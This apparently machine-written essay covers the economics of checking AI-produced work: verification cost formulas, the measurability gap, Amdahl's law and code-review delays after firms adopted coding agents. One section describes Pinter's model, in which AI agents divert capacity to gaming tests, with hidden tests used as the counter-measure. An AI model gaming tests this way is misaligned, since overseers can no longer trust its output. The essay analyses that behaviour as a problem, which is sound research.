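# The costs of verification, monitoring and trust when AI makes production cheap

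## What checking costs and how to count it

Verification means checking whether something that another person or a machine has made is correct or fit for use. Factories inspect parts, newspapers check facts, and companies pay auditors to go through their accounts. This work has always cost money, but often much less than making the thing being checked. Artificial intelligence has raised checking's share of the total cost, because a language model can write a computer program, a proof or a long report for a few dollars, while the person who must decide whether to rely on it reads no faster than before. The net saving depends on the cost of checking and on what happens when an error gets through.

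### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a consultancy asks a language model for a report on the Polish heat pump market. The *production cost* is what the consultancy spends to get one unchecked draft, which includes the model's computing time and a few minutes of somebody's typing. The *verification cost* is what it spends to find out whether that draft is correct. An analyst opens the sources, recomputes the growth rates and checks whether the subsidy described in chapter three still exists.

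*Monitoring cost* begins once the consultancy produces such reports every week. The supplier updates the model, a statistics office rearranges its website, and clients start to ask about countries with poor data. Engineers use the word "drift" for such changes in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that make earlier test results less valid. Somebody has to keep checking for drift, usually by reviewing a sample of reports, even if last spring's reports were all fine.

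*Trust cost* arises when one party relies on work it cannot fully check. The client who buys the heat pump report will not redo the research. Either the client pays for a second opinion, or the consultancy pays to make its word more credible, such as through an outside audit or an insured guarantee.

Verification is a new cost for every report, while the cost of monitoring the system is shared across all of them. If a consultancy spends $1,000 a month on monitoring, that adds $10 to the cost of each report when it issues 100 that month, and $1 when it issues 1,000.

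Checks can go wrong in two ways. An *escaped error* is a wrong report that passes the analyst's check and later causes a loss. A *false alarm* is a correct report that the analyst rejects. Counting either requires the *ground truth*, the correct answer or real outcome used to judge both the report and the check.

### Why some work is easier to check than to make

Filling in a sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in seconds. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the puzzle to explain P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to check, though by late November 2026 nobody had published a proof. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's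 Law*, calls the everyday version of this pattern "asymmetry of verification".

Plenty of work lacks this property. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sorts examples by how hard they are to check. He counts it as easy to establish that code passes a specific test and hard to establish that it fulfils a specification, because a specification covers situations that nobody has tried yet. He also counts medical papers as hard to check. A model can write in seconds that a drug lowers deaths over ten years. A careful reader can find out whether the paper's statistics add up, but nobody can confirm the claim until doctors have followed patients for ten years. The heat pump report contains both easy and hard cases. The analyst can check a column total in seconds and last year's sales figure in a few minutes, but can do little to check the forecast for 2035 except wait.

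*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing misleading news articles with the cost of checking them. Language models wrote the articles, and an AI agent with web search checked them. Checking an article cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing it. The articles were false by design, so the ratio for an honest report with honest references should fall towards the lower end of that range or below it.

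Length makes the problem worse. Suppose half of all reports are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. A checker picks claims from one report at random and finds nothing wrong. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows that to be 80% sure the report is clean, the checker must examine 5 claims in a 10-claim report, but 40 in an 80-claim report. For 90%, the figures are 7 and 53. A model can expand a report from 10 claims to 80 for pennies, but the checker's work grows about eightfold.

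A check that takes less work may catch less. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an easy local test, a full recomputation and a superficial look at whether an answer seems plausible. In its biological examples, anyone can check the reverse complement of a DNA sequence letter by letter, but a proposed protein-coding stretch may pass several easy tests and fail only under a longer scan.

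The total time spent on verification also depends on how many people check the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If twelve board members each spend an hour checking the same report, verification takes twelve person-hours. Extra effort in producing a report can therefore save its readers a good deal of time. Cunningham suggests asking a model for an answer together with a way of verifying it, as programmers already do when they ask for a program and its tests.

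*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy on this difference. It defines the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks machines can do affordably minus the share people can affordably verify.

### Credence goods and agency costs

Buyers of some goods never learn their quality, even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these *credence goods*. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, contrasts them with petrol, whose properties everybody knows, clothes, which a buyer inspects in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge only after drinking it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver never learns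 that the repair was needless. The ten-year drug claim is not quite a credence good, because the answer is eventually known. A consultancy's advice often is one, because a client who follows it never sees how the other choice would have turned out.

*Agency costs* come from a different branch of economics. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, studied what happens when a principal hires an agent (here a person, not an AI) and leaves some decisions to them. The agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or promise compensation (bonding), and the harm from decisions that still differ from the ones best for the principal (residual loss). Jensen and Meckling count verification, budget limits and operating rules as monitoring. Bonding is a trust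 cost that the agent pays, which helps explain why managers hire independent auditors to vouch for their own accounts. Errors that escape checking are part of the residual loss. When an AI model does the work, the company that supplies or runs it has to do the bonding, since a model has no money to pledge.

### The cost of one correct report

A single formula can hold most of this. Let g be the production cost of a draft and v the cost of checking it. Let q be the share of drafts that are correct, s the share of wrong drafts that the check catches, f the share of correct drafts that it wrongly rejects, and L the loss from an escaped error. The cost of one correct, accepted report is then

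C = [g + v + (1 − q)(1 − s)L] / [q(1 − f)]

The numerator is the expected spending per draft. The consultancy pays g and v for every draft. A share 1 − q of drafts are wrong, the analyst misses a share 1 − s of those, and each miss costs L. The denominator is the share of drafts that are both correct and accepted, so the result includes the cost of failed drafts in the cost of each successful one. The calculation assumes that the consultancy replaces rejected drafts with new ones that each have the same chance of being right. It therefore understates the cost of using a model that makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same question.

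Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, compare language models using a simpler version of the formula. They divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which is g/q in the notation here. They leave out the cost of checking, which is fine for benchmark questions with known answers, but in other settings somebody has to pay to find out which attempts succeeded.

The figures in the following table are invented. In every column the check catches 80% of errors (s = 0.8), an escaped error costs $500, and there are no false alarms.

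| Per draft | Person | AI | AI, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production (g) | $200 | $2 | $0 |
| Checking (v) | $20 | $30 | $30 |
| Expected loss from escaped errors | $5 | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $225 | $52 | $50 |
| Share of drafts correct (q) | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| **Cost per correct accepted report** | **about $237** | **$65** | **$62.50** |

The AI report costs a little over a quarter as much as the human one, but on Erol and colleagues' measure, without checking or escaped errors, it would look about 84 times cheaper ($2.50 against $211). Checking and escaped errors make up 11% of spending on the human report and 96% on the AI one. Even a free model would therefore take only $2.50 off the AI report's $65 cost. Halving the cost of the check would bring the total down to about $46, and raising the share of correct drafts from 80% to 90% would save nearly as much.

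False alarms cost more when drafts are expensive. If the analyst wrongly rejected a tenth of all correct drafts, the cost of the AI report would rise from $65 to about $72, and the cost of the human one from $237 to about $263.

The $2 is close to one recent measurement. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the language model GLM 5.2 on 220 professional tasks across 44 occupations, and their averages imply a running cost of about $1.92 per task. The tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released a year earlier. In the paper *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that an expert needs seven hours on average for a task in the full benchmark, and that expert graders took over an hour for each comparison of rival deliverables in the public subset. Ranking two deliverables is not the same as verifying one, but $30 for a check looks low for work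 of this kind.

Zeinali and colleagues also found that experts who used AI spent only about 23% less time than experts who worked alone, counting time spent on prompting, monitoring, review and correction. If the analyst's part in the example cost 77% of $200, or $154, instead of $30, the AI route would cost $220 and lose most of its advantage. This calculation is too pessimistic about the AI route, because the experts were also repairing the drafts, so more of their reports should have been right at the end. Still, the result suggests that the real v can be several times what a manager would guess.

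The cost per correct report also depends on what happens to rejected drafts. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who catches an AI error redoes the task by hand. With the invented figures, 16% of drafts would then need $200 of human work each. If the redone reports were all correct, each correct report would cost $87.50 instead of $65.

### When checking every report stops paying

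A check prevents an average loss of (1 − q)sL per draft. If there are no false alarms, checking every draft pays when v is less than that, or when the share of wrong drafts is above v/(sL). In the example the threshold is 30/(0.8 × 500), or 7.5%. With 20% of drafts wrong, dropping the check would raise the cost of a correct report from $65 to about $128.

If the model improves until 98% of its drafts are correct, full checking costs about $35 per correct report and no checking about $12, so the consultancy saves money by sending the reports out unread. If an escaped error costs $5,000 instead of $500, the threshold falls to 0.75% and checking saves money again, at about $53 per correct report compared with $104 without it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* finds that small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can move the worker from doing the task alone to delegating it with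 checks, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a version of this rule for manufacturers in 1986, when he argued that a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains that the tipping point is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. This is v/L, the same threshold that applies when a check is perfect. Inspecting only some of the parts helps little when defects are rare. In Baudin's example, a supplier has three defects per million parts, and inspecting 260 parts from a delivery of 1,000 raises the chance that the delivery is free of defects from 99.6% to 99.7%.

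The rule's weak point is L. Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but concedes that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Applying the rule to reports adds another difficulty. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists among the rule's assumptions that a defective part will make the finished product fail its final test, so the factory always finds out. A consultancy has no final test, and where its advice is a credence good, most errors will never show up in its records. A manager who estimated L from complaints would set it too low and stop checking too early. The same happens when somebody else bears the loss. If an error costs the client $4,500 and the consultancy $500, the consultancy minimizes its own costs by stopping at 98% accuracy, although the two parties together would be better off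 if it kept checking.

The number of errors that get through also depends on volume. For example, if 100 reports are 80% accurate and checking catches 16 of the 20 errors, four remain, whereas 1,000 unchecked reports that are 98% accurate contain 20.

Spending more can also make most checks stronger. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that a stronger check is justified when its extra cost does not exceed the extra loss it prevents. For the consultancy, catching 95% of errors instead of 80% is worth at most $15 a draft when 80% of drafts are correct, and at most $1.50 when 98% are.

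That condition holds for a single step with a given error rate. The paper also covers chains in which an AI agent's output becomes the input to its next step, and the calculation changes because errors carry over. Suppose each step adds a fresh error 2% of the time. If nobody checks for inherited errors, the chain is almost certain to go wrong eventually. If a check removes 80% of inherited errors at every step, the share of wrong outputs settles at about 2.5%. A manager who dropped the check because a single step has only a 2% error rate would be making a serious mistake.

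### Amdahl's law

The same reasoning applies to time. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a system helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. *Amdahl’s law and agentic coding* illustrates this with a recipe that needs 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, yet dinner still takes 46 minutes instead of 60. If a part makes up a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

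1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

If writing is 30% of the work on a report, and research, checking and discussion with the client are the rest, a model that writes twice as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of about 1.18. With infinitely fast writing, the factor is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The 30% is a fair figure for software, where Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the development lifecycle. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) applies Amdahl's law in the same way, with human code review as the part that more machine-written code can't shorten.

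Free generation saved only $2.50 in the table because production was only 4% of spending, an example of Amdahl's law applied to money. Similarly, a budget of $3,200 pays for writing and checking 100 AI drafts at $32 each. If the writing were free, the same budget would pay for 106. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery with AI, finds more generally that when verification costs much more than generation, the capacity to verify determines the pace of discovery.

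Amdahl's formula also treats the remaining 70% as fixed, which may be optimistic if machine drafts need more checking than human ones did. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* calls the checking time to be subtracted from the time saved on the draft a "verification tax". If instant writing saves 30 hours on a 100-hour job, ten extra hours of checking would cut the speed-up from 1.4 to 1.25.

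Human work doesn't necessarily become a smaller share of a bigger job, either. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a collection of small decisions, some of which are new to the AI and need human judgement. In that model, human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with no intermediate case. Better checking tools, for example, can still reduce the human share. If the consultancy halved the time it spends on everything except writing, instant writing would make the whole job about 2.9 times faster instead of 1.4.

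## The argument that human checking will limit growth

Amdahl's law describes one job or one company. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu apply a similar idea to the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They expect more computing power to keep lowering the cost of production, while verification still depends on people, who have limited hours and need years to gain experience. On this view, people's capacity to check work will replace intelligence as the limit on growth.

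*Some Simple Economics of AGI* came out in February 2026, and its latest listed revision dates from the same month. It had readers well outside economics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, called it "fun", and the magazine Farsight fairly described it as a model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations all at once. Its core is a set of equations with short proofs, but the sections on liability and on markets for verification are sketches, and the full mathematics has been promised for a later version.

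### The two costs

The cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / [K_C (A + K_IP)]

H is the amount of information the task involves, which is high for business strategy and low for sorting invoices. K_C is the stock of computing power. A is public knowledge, such as scientific papers and open software, and K_IP is private knowledge, such as a company's records of unusual cases. Doubling either the computing power or the total stock of knowledge halves the cost of every task.

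The cost of verifying a task is

c_H = w(S) × t_fb / S

S is the checker's experience and w(S) is the wage for somebody with that experience. The feedback time, t_fb, is how long it takes for the result to become known. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment can take years to succeed or fail. Experience is in the denominator because an expert can often predict the result without waiting for it.

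For example, suppose a checker earns $100 an hour and has an experience level of 2, compared with 1 for a new graduate. If tests reveal a programming error in six minutes, verification costs 100 × 0.1 / 2, or $5. If it takes a working year of 2,000 hours to find out whether a sales forecast was right, verification costs $100,000. A company willing to spend $500 would verify the program but not the forecast. A checker with twice the experience would halve both costs at the same wage, but at three times the wage the costs would rise to $7.50 and $150,000. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this rise the "verification cost disease".

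The $100,000 is high because the authors count the whole period in which the checker is responsible for an error that nobody has noticed yet, not only the time spent checking. Their c_H is therefore broader than the usual verification cost, since it also includes the risk of a missed error. It probably overstates that risk. One person can be responsible for 40 forecasts at once, and in this example the equation would put the cost of checking them at $4 million, or 20 times that person's salary. Multiplying the chance of an error by the damage it would do, as an insurer might, would give a more natural figure.

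### Four zones of work

The model divides all work into four zones by comparing c_A with the wage of a person who could do the task, and c_H with a budget B, the most anyone will pay to verify it. The examples here are invented tasks at the consultancy that writes reports on heat pumps.

| | Affordable to verify (c_H < B) | Too expensive to verify (c_H ≥ B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is cheaper (c_A < w)** | Safe industrial zone: turning sales data into charts | Runaway risk zone: forecasting the market in 2035 |
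| **Person is cheaper (c_A ≥ w)** | Artisan zone: photographing the boiler in a client's cellar | Pure tacit zone: winning over a distrustful minister |

The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose machines can affordably do 70 of 100 tasks and people can affordably verify 50, with 40 tasks in both groups. The verifiable share is then 40%, and the measurability gap is 70 minus 50, or 20 percentage points. The runaway risk zone is larger, at 30 tasks, because the gap also subtracts the ten tasks that people can affordably verify but machines can't yet affordably do. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this difference. It disappears once machines can affordably do everything. In this example, the gap would then be 50 percentage points and the runaway risk zone would contain 50 tasks.

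### The loss of junior training

Computing power lowers c_A. The authors also expect c_H to rise, because people learn to check work by first doing it, and companies are giving the routine work of beginners to machines. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience changes at the rate

T_m + T_sim − dS

where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend practising in simulations, and d is the rate at which experience goes out of date. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d.

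Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on simulated practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 6. If machines take over most of the routine work and the time people spend on it falls to a tenth, experience eventually settles at 2, and verification costs three times as much at the same wage. Experience would still be about 4 after seven years, so a company would get the savings long before it noticed the full damage. Raising simulated practice from a tenth of people's time to half would prevent the loss, but somebody would have to pay for work that produces nothing to sell.

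The equation does not include time spent checking, so people in this model learn nothing from it. That seems too pessimistic. If an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of doing the work, and all the time freed from routine work went into checking, the fall in experience would be half as large.

As evidence, the paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI replaced work instead of supporting it. This shows that companies employ fewer beginners, but it is too early to tell whether the next generation of experts will be worse at checking.

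Experts face a related problem, called the "codifier's curse". Each time a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by a machine, the correction becomes training data for a machine that needs fewer corrections. No single expert gains by refusing the work, because a competitor will accept it. The same corrections could also train a better automatic checker, which would affect how much the gap widens.

### Who bears the loss

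Nothing forces companies to stay out of the runaway risk zone. In the model, a company raises its verification budget until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of its own losses. It therefore checks too little when others bear part of the loss, like the consultancy whose client bears most of the cost of an error. It also ignores the tools and precedents that its checks would create for other companies. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray quotes Catalini: "If we do not invest in verification, we're accumulating hidden risk." The remedies in the paper include strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would raise B by making companies bear more of the loss.

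Responsibility also affects what companies can buy from each other. Economists have long explained companies as a way to avoid the costs of arranging everything through the market. AI agents that find outside services and connect them lower those costs, so companies should buy more of their work as components. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that this shift will stop where output is costly to verify or where responsibility for it cannot pass to somebody else. An outside supplier can extract figures from documents, since the buyer can compare them with the page. Signing off an audit is different, because somebody must later be able to show the evidence and defend the decision. Legal work may divide, with drafting bought as a component and filed commitments kept under the control of whoever answers for them.

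Hydari and Muzaffar add a cost that buyers may overlook, which they call "rule debt". For example, an employee tells an AI agent when to escalate an insurance claim, and the instruction becomes company policy without an owner, a version history or a test. The company must eventually find such rules and reconcile them with its official ones. Hydari and Muzaffar support their theory with examples from five fields but do not test it statistically. The theory implies that cheaper evaluation tools would let companies buy more components, except where the law or a profession assigns responsibility to a particular party.

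### How much of the gap the model assumes

The prediction that the gap will widen follows almost directly from the two cost equations, because computing power appears in the first but not the second. If computing power grows while everything else stays the same, machines can do more tasks but people can verify only as many as before. Anyone who thinks computing power will also make verification cheaper has no reason to accept the result.

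Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that verification depends on human time, but they define verification in a way that prevents progress in automatic checking from disproving this. They count any check that becomes measurable as execution. When programmers write a test that replaces an hour of reading, that hour no longer counts as verification, and the test counts as part of the machine's work. Only the checks that still need people count as verification. They do allow that better tools can shorten the feedback time, but they treat such tools as investments that society must choose to make, not as an automatic result of cheaper computing.

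The paper's long-run result requires that computing power has no effect on verification. Suppose instead that feedback time is inversely proportional to K_C raised to the power 0.1. A thousandfold increase in computing power would then halve the cost of verification and cut the cost of automation to a thousandth, so the gap could widen for a long time. With enough computing power, however, every task would become affordable to verify and the gap would close. Making up for a fall in experience from 6 to 2 would take about 59,000 times as much computing power. The paper's warning about the transition requires only that computing power has a weak effect on verification, which is much easier to believe.

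*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) has a formula that keeps automatic checks in view. The share of outputs that somebody or something can check is

min{1, m + (1 − m)V/(κG)}

Here m is the share of checking that machines can scale up, V is the available human capacity, κ is the human capacity that each output needs, and G is the number of outputs. If m is 0.2 and there are enough people for half the human work, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Doubling the number of outputs without adding people lowers the share to 40%, but it cannot fall below 20% however many outputs are added. If m were 0.9, the same doubling would leave 92.5% checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that the verifiable share could fall to zero as machine labour grows. In this formula, that would require m to be zero.

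The formula also suggests looking at how much of the checking has passed to machines and whether human capacity has kept up. A rise in complaints or retractions is weaker evidence because, as *Execution and Evaluation* notes, it does not by itself show that overloaded checkers are the cause.

### What limits growth in the model

Amdahl's law sets a ceiling on how much faster a job can go. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses a formula without such a ceiling, multiplying human oversight, raised to the power 1 − α, by measurable work, raised to the power α, to get effective labour. If α is 0.5 and measurable work grows a hundredfold while oversight stays constant, effective labour grows tenfold. Scarce human checking therefore slows growth in this part of the model but doesn't stop it. The authors say they chose this form because it is easy to work with.

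The greater danger comes from unverified work. Part of it departs from what people wanted and uses up resources, at a rate of

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

where τ is the degree to which the machines' behaviour matches human intentions, s_v is the verifiable share and L_a is the amount of machine labour. With τ at 0.9 and a verifiable share of 40%, six of every 100 units of machine labour become a drain on the economy. Machine labour grows in step with capital in the model, so the drain works like extra wear and tear on everything the economy owns. If it becomes large enough, measured output can look healthy while less and less is left for people to consume or invest. The authors call this a "Hollow Economy".

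The model also makes the strong assumption that unverified work produces nothing of value, even when it does no harm. The consultancy in the earlier example saved money by sending out reports unread once 98% of them were correct. Its clients would have found most of those reports useful, but in this model the reports would add nothing to output.

The model also leaves out partial checking, since a task is either affordable to verify or it isn't. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker chooses how intensively to check. One of the paper's cost functions is s + s²/2, where s runs from 0 (no checking) to 1 (full checking), so checking at half intensity costs 0.625, compared with 1.5 for full intensity. A company that cannot afford the full check may still find the cheaper one worthwhile, and Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves expect companies to sample.

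### Letting AI check AI

Computing power does affect the cost of verification in one variant of the model, where a company can use AI as the checker. The cost is then the smaller of w × t_fb/S and ξ/K_C, where ξ is the computation the check needs. The second figure falls towards zero as computing power grows, so every task eventually becomes affordable to verify.

Catalini, Hui and Wu call it an illusion that AI checking closes the measurability gap. If the models that write and check a report learned from similar data, the checking model may miss the other's mistakes, so the gap can appear to close while errors get through. In their equations, τ falls at a rate that depends on the measurability gap multiplied by a sensitivity η, and AI checking multiplies η by a penalty κ_corr, which they assume is much greater than 1.

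The paper's equations don't fully support its warning. If the penalty is 10, AI checking makes matters worse only when it closes less than nine-tenths of the gap. If it closes the whole gap, there is no drift, because the penalty multiplies zero. The paper's result holds only if the equations keep using the gap that would exist with human checkers alone, and that assumption guarantees that AI checking can only do harm. The worry about shared errors is still reasonable, but its importance depends on how often two models make the same mistake. Researchers can measure this, but the paper gives no estimate of the penalty.

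### More ideas and cheaper checks

In December 2025, two months before the paper came out, Cunningham predicted that language models would make checking cheaper too. He expects documents to come with a checklist on which several models confirm that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. Mathematicians already use proof checkers this way, and programmers use tests. He also thinks that models may be better at refereeing than at writing.

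In one of his two models, which he calls "very hasty", somebody has several ideas of unknown value and can pay a fixed amount to find out what any one of them is worth. Economists call this search problem Pandora's box problem. The best strategy is to keep checking ideas until one is worth at least σ, the threshold at which the average gain from checking one more idea equals the cost of checking it.

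Suppose each idea is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $100, and only the best one is useful. The threshold is $60 if a check costs $8 and $80 if it costs $2. Cunningham's formula gives the following average values, after subtracting the cost of the checks.

| Number of ideas | Check costs $8 | Check costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 | $48 |
| 10 | $60 | $79 |
| Unlimited | $60 | $80 |

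Going from one idea to ten adds $18 when checks are expensive and $31 when they are cheap. Making checks cheaper adds $6 when there is one idea and $19 when there are ten. Each improvement makes the other more valuable, so an AI that both produced more ideas and made checks cheaper would add more than the sum of the two separate gains.

The table also shows the bottleneck that worries Catalini, Hui and Wu. When each check costs $8, ideas beyond the tenth are worth almost nothing. The two sides could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether AI will reduce the cost of a check from $8 to $2.

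Cunningham's model assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that all ideas look equally good beforehand. A system that could rank its ideas first would need fewer checks. *NOVA* shows that when ideas can be ranked, there is no general rule for dividing effort between generating and verifying them, because the best division depends on how quickly the chance of success falls down the ranking.

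The prediction is most convincing where the answer depends on human judgement or on the document itself. A model can check a report for contradictions, but it can't verify today a forecast of how many heat pumps Poles will buy in 2035. Cunningham makes a similar distinction about reputation, which he expects to matter less where checking is easy and more where the truth lies in the outside world and is hard to establish.

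His other model explains why. Readers see a mixture of quality and polish, and polish used to be a fair guide to quality, since better books tended to have better covers. If AI gives everyone polish, readers will rely more on the author's name, which will hurt newcomers. The name will matter less if AI also lets readers observe quality directly. Cunningham quotes Ryan Briggs, who predicts that the greater reliance on names will dominate in the short to medium term and hit junior researchers hardest.

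### Whether judgement is the real limit

Other economists think something besides checking will be scarce. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model people who use tools to improve a task step by step. The tools replace skill in carrying out the work, but not "opportunity judgment", the ability to see where a process could begin or improve. For example, a consultancy that could produce any report in a minute would still have to know which reports were worth writing. In the model, opportunity judgment becomes more valuable as the tools get better.

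Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that machines will learn to find opportunities too. They also argue that judgement and verification are limited in different ways. A partner who can recognize a good report may judge one agent's work well but have no time to judge the work of 100.

Liang gives a reason to think some human work would remain even if checking took no human effort. In that model, the human effort on a task that AI cannot check for itself is roughly (ν + c_v)E, where E is the size of the task, ν is the share of decisions that are new to the AI, and c_v is the human checking needed per unit of work. With ν at 0.1 and c_v at 0.3, a 100-hour task takes 40 hours of human effort. Perfect automatic checking would reduce that to 10 hours, but a 1,000-hour task would still take 100. This work would remain because a check can show that a report is wrong without showing what the client wanted.

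This is more hopeful than *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, since better checking would save three-quarters of the human effort. It also means that if verification stopped being the bottleneck, something else would become one.

### When owners can buy verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu conclude that companies will buy too little verification whenever somebody else bears part of the loss. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, lets wages respond and reaches a less certain answer.

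In the model, each company hands its AI capacity to an agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent cares about both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. Owners can reduce the weight the agent gives that score by paying for verification, such as hidden tests. Verification of intensity s multiplies this weight by e^(−s) and costs an amount proportional to s², so cutting the weight to a quarter costs four times as much as cutting it to half.

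If one company verifies more, its agent does more useful work and the company wants more employees. When all companies do this, they compete for the same fixed number of workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents move some capacity back to the unauthorized task. The improvement is smaller than each owner expected, because each calculated it using the old wage. If that were the only effect, owners would buy slightly too much verification, and people would be better off if all owners cut back a little.

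An opposing effect leads owners to buy too little verification. The more capacity agents divert, the more likely a common loss is to hit all companies, for example through systems they share, and no single owner takes this into account. Either effect can be larger, so Pinter finds that owners do not necessarily buy too little.

In the model, it does help if companies move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Useful output stays about the same because better control makes up for the smaller capacity, while the agents divert less and the risk of a common loss falls. A government following this result would care more about how companies divide their AI budgets than about whether they spend more on verification.

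In Pinter's model, owners can buy as much verification as they are willing to pay for and face no shortage of experienced checkers, so the model doesn't test whether such a shortage will occur. It also has no measured values for how much agents divert. Pinter asked four language models for plausible figures, and their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. These figures are guesses, and Pinter suggests that the next step could be to estimate the model from data on what agents do.

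## Code review after firms adopted coding agents

Software is a good place to look for the shortage of human checking that Catalini, Hui and Wu predict. Programmers took up AI earlier than most professions, and the websites they use to manage code record who proposed each change, who checked it and when it became part of the product. Three large studies use these records to track what happened to the extra code.

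### From code to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers pay in instalments. The developer works on a separate copy of the shop's code and saves each set of related edits as a *commit*. When the feature seems ready, the developer opens a *pull request* to have colleagues check the change before it joins the main code. A colleague reads it, asks questions or requests corrections, and eventually approves it. Somebody then merges the change, and customers get it with the next *release*.

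The work of verifying a change falls on the colleague who reads it, not on its author. That matters little when a feature takes a week to write and an hour to read. Earlier AI assistants mostly suggested the next few lines of code, but many firms now use *coding agents*, AI systems that can write, run and correct code with little supervision. A developer with an agent can open several pull requests in a day.

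Researchers have good reason to use records rather than developers' own estimates of the time they save. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been 20% faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys.

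### What happened at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use data from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The data cover code on the website GitHub, tasks in the tracking program Jira, and calendars. Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton can compare firms that have adopted them with firms that have not yet done so. For example, if pull requests rise from 100 to 150 a month at a firm that adopts agents, and from 100 to 115 at firms that have not yet adopted them, the estimated effect is 35 pull requests a month, because the other 15 would probably have come anyway.

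The method works if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopted the tools depended on how long legal approval, security checks and small trials took, and that this has little to do with the firm's growth. But a well-run firm might both approve tools quickly and improve faster for other reasons.

The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms. A November version covers 655 firms but adds five months of data, through August 2026. The November figures here come from summaries by Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, and Yamashita (2026), *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算*, a Japanese news article.

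| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Finished projects or large features | Small rise, not significant | +18% |

The results were more favourable in the November version than in the August one. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in finished tasks of more than 12%, and the November estimate is slightly above that limit. The extra months or the different set of firms could explain the change. Even so, finished tasks grew less than a third as much as lines of code. In August, they also tested whether tasks had become bigger, by predicting how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no sign of this.

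Much of the extra code was waiting for review. Before firms adopted agents, a pull request took an average of 3.56 days from submission to merging. In the November version, that time was 56% longer a year after adoption, or about five and a half days. The wait for review to start grew by 60%, and the time from the start of review to merging by 59%.

Waits for code review can grow much faster than the number of changes submitted. In a simple textbook model with random arrivals, if a reviewer can handle 16 half-hour reviews a day and receives 12, each change waits an average of an hour and a half. If the number of changes rises by a fifth, to 14.4 a day, the average wait triples to four and a half hours. With 35.7% more changes, more than 16 would arrive each day and the queue would grow without limit. The firm would then have to find more time for review or skip some of it.

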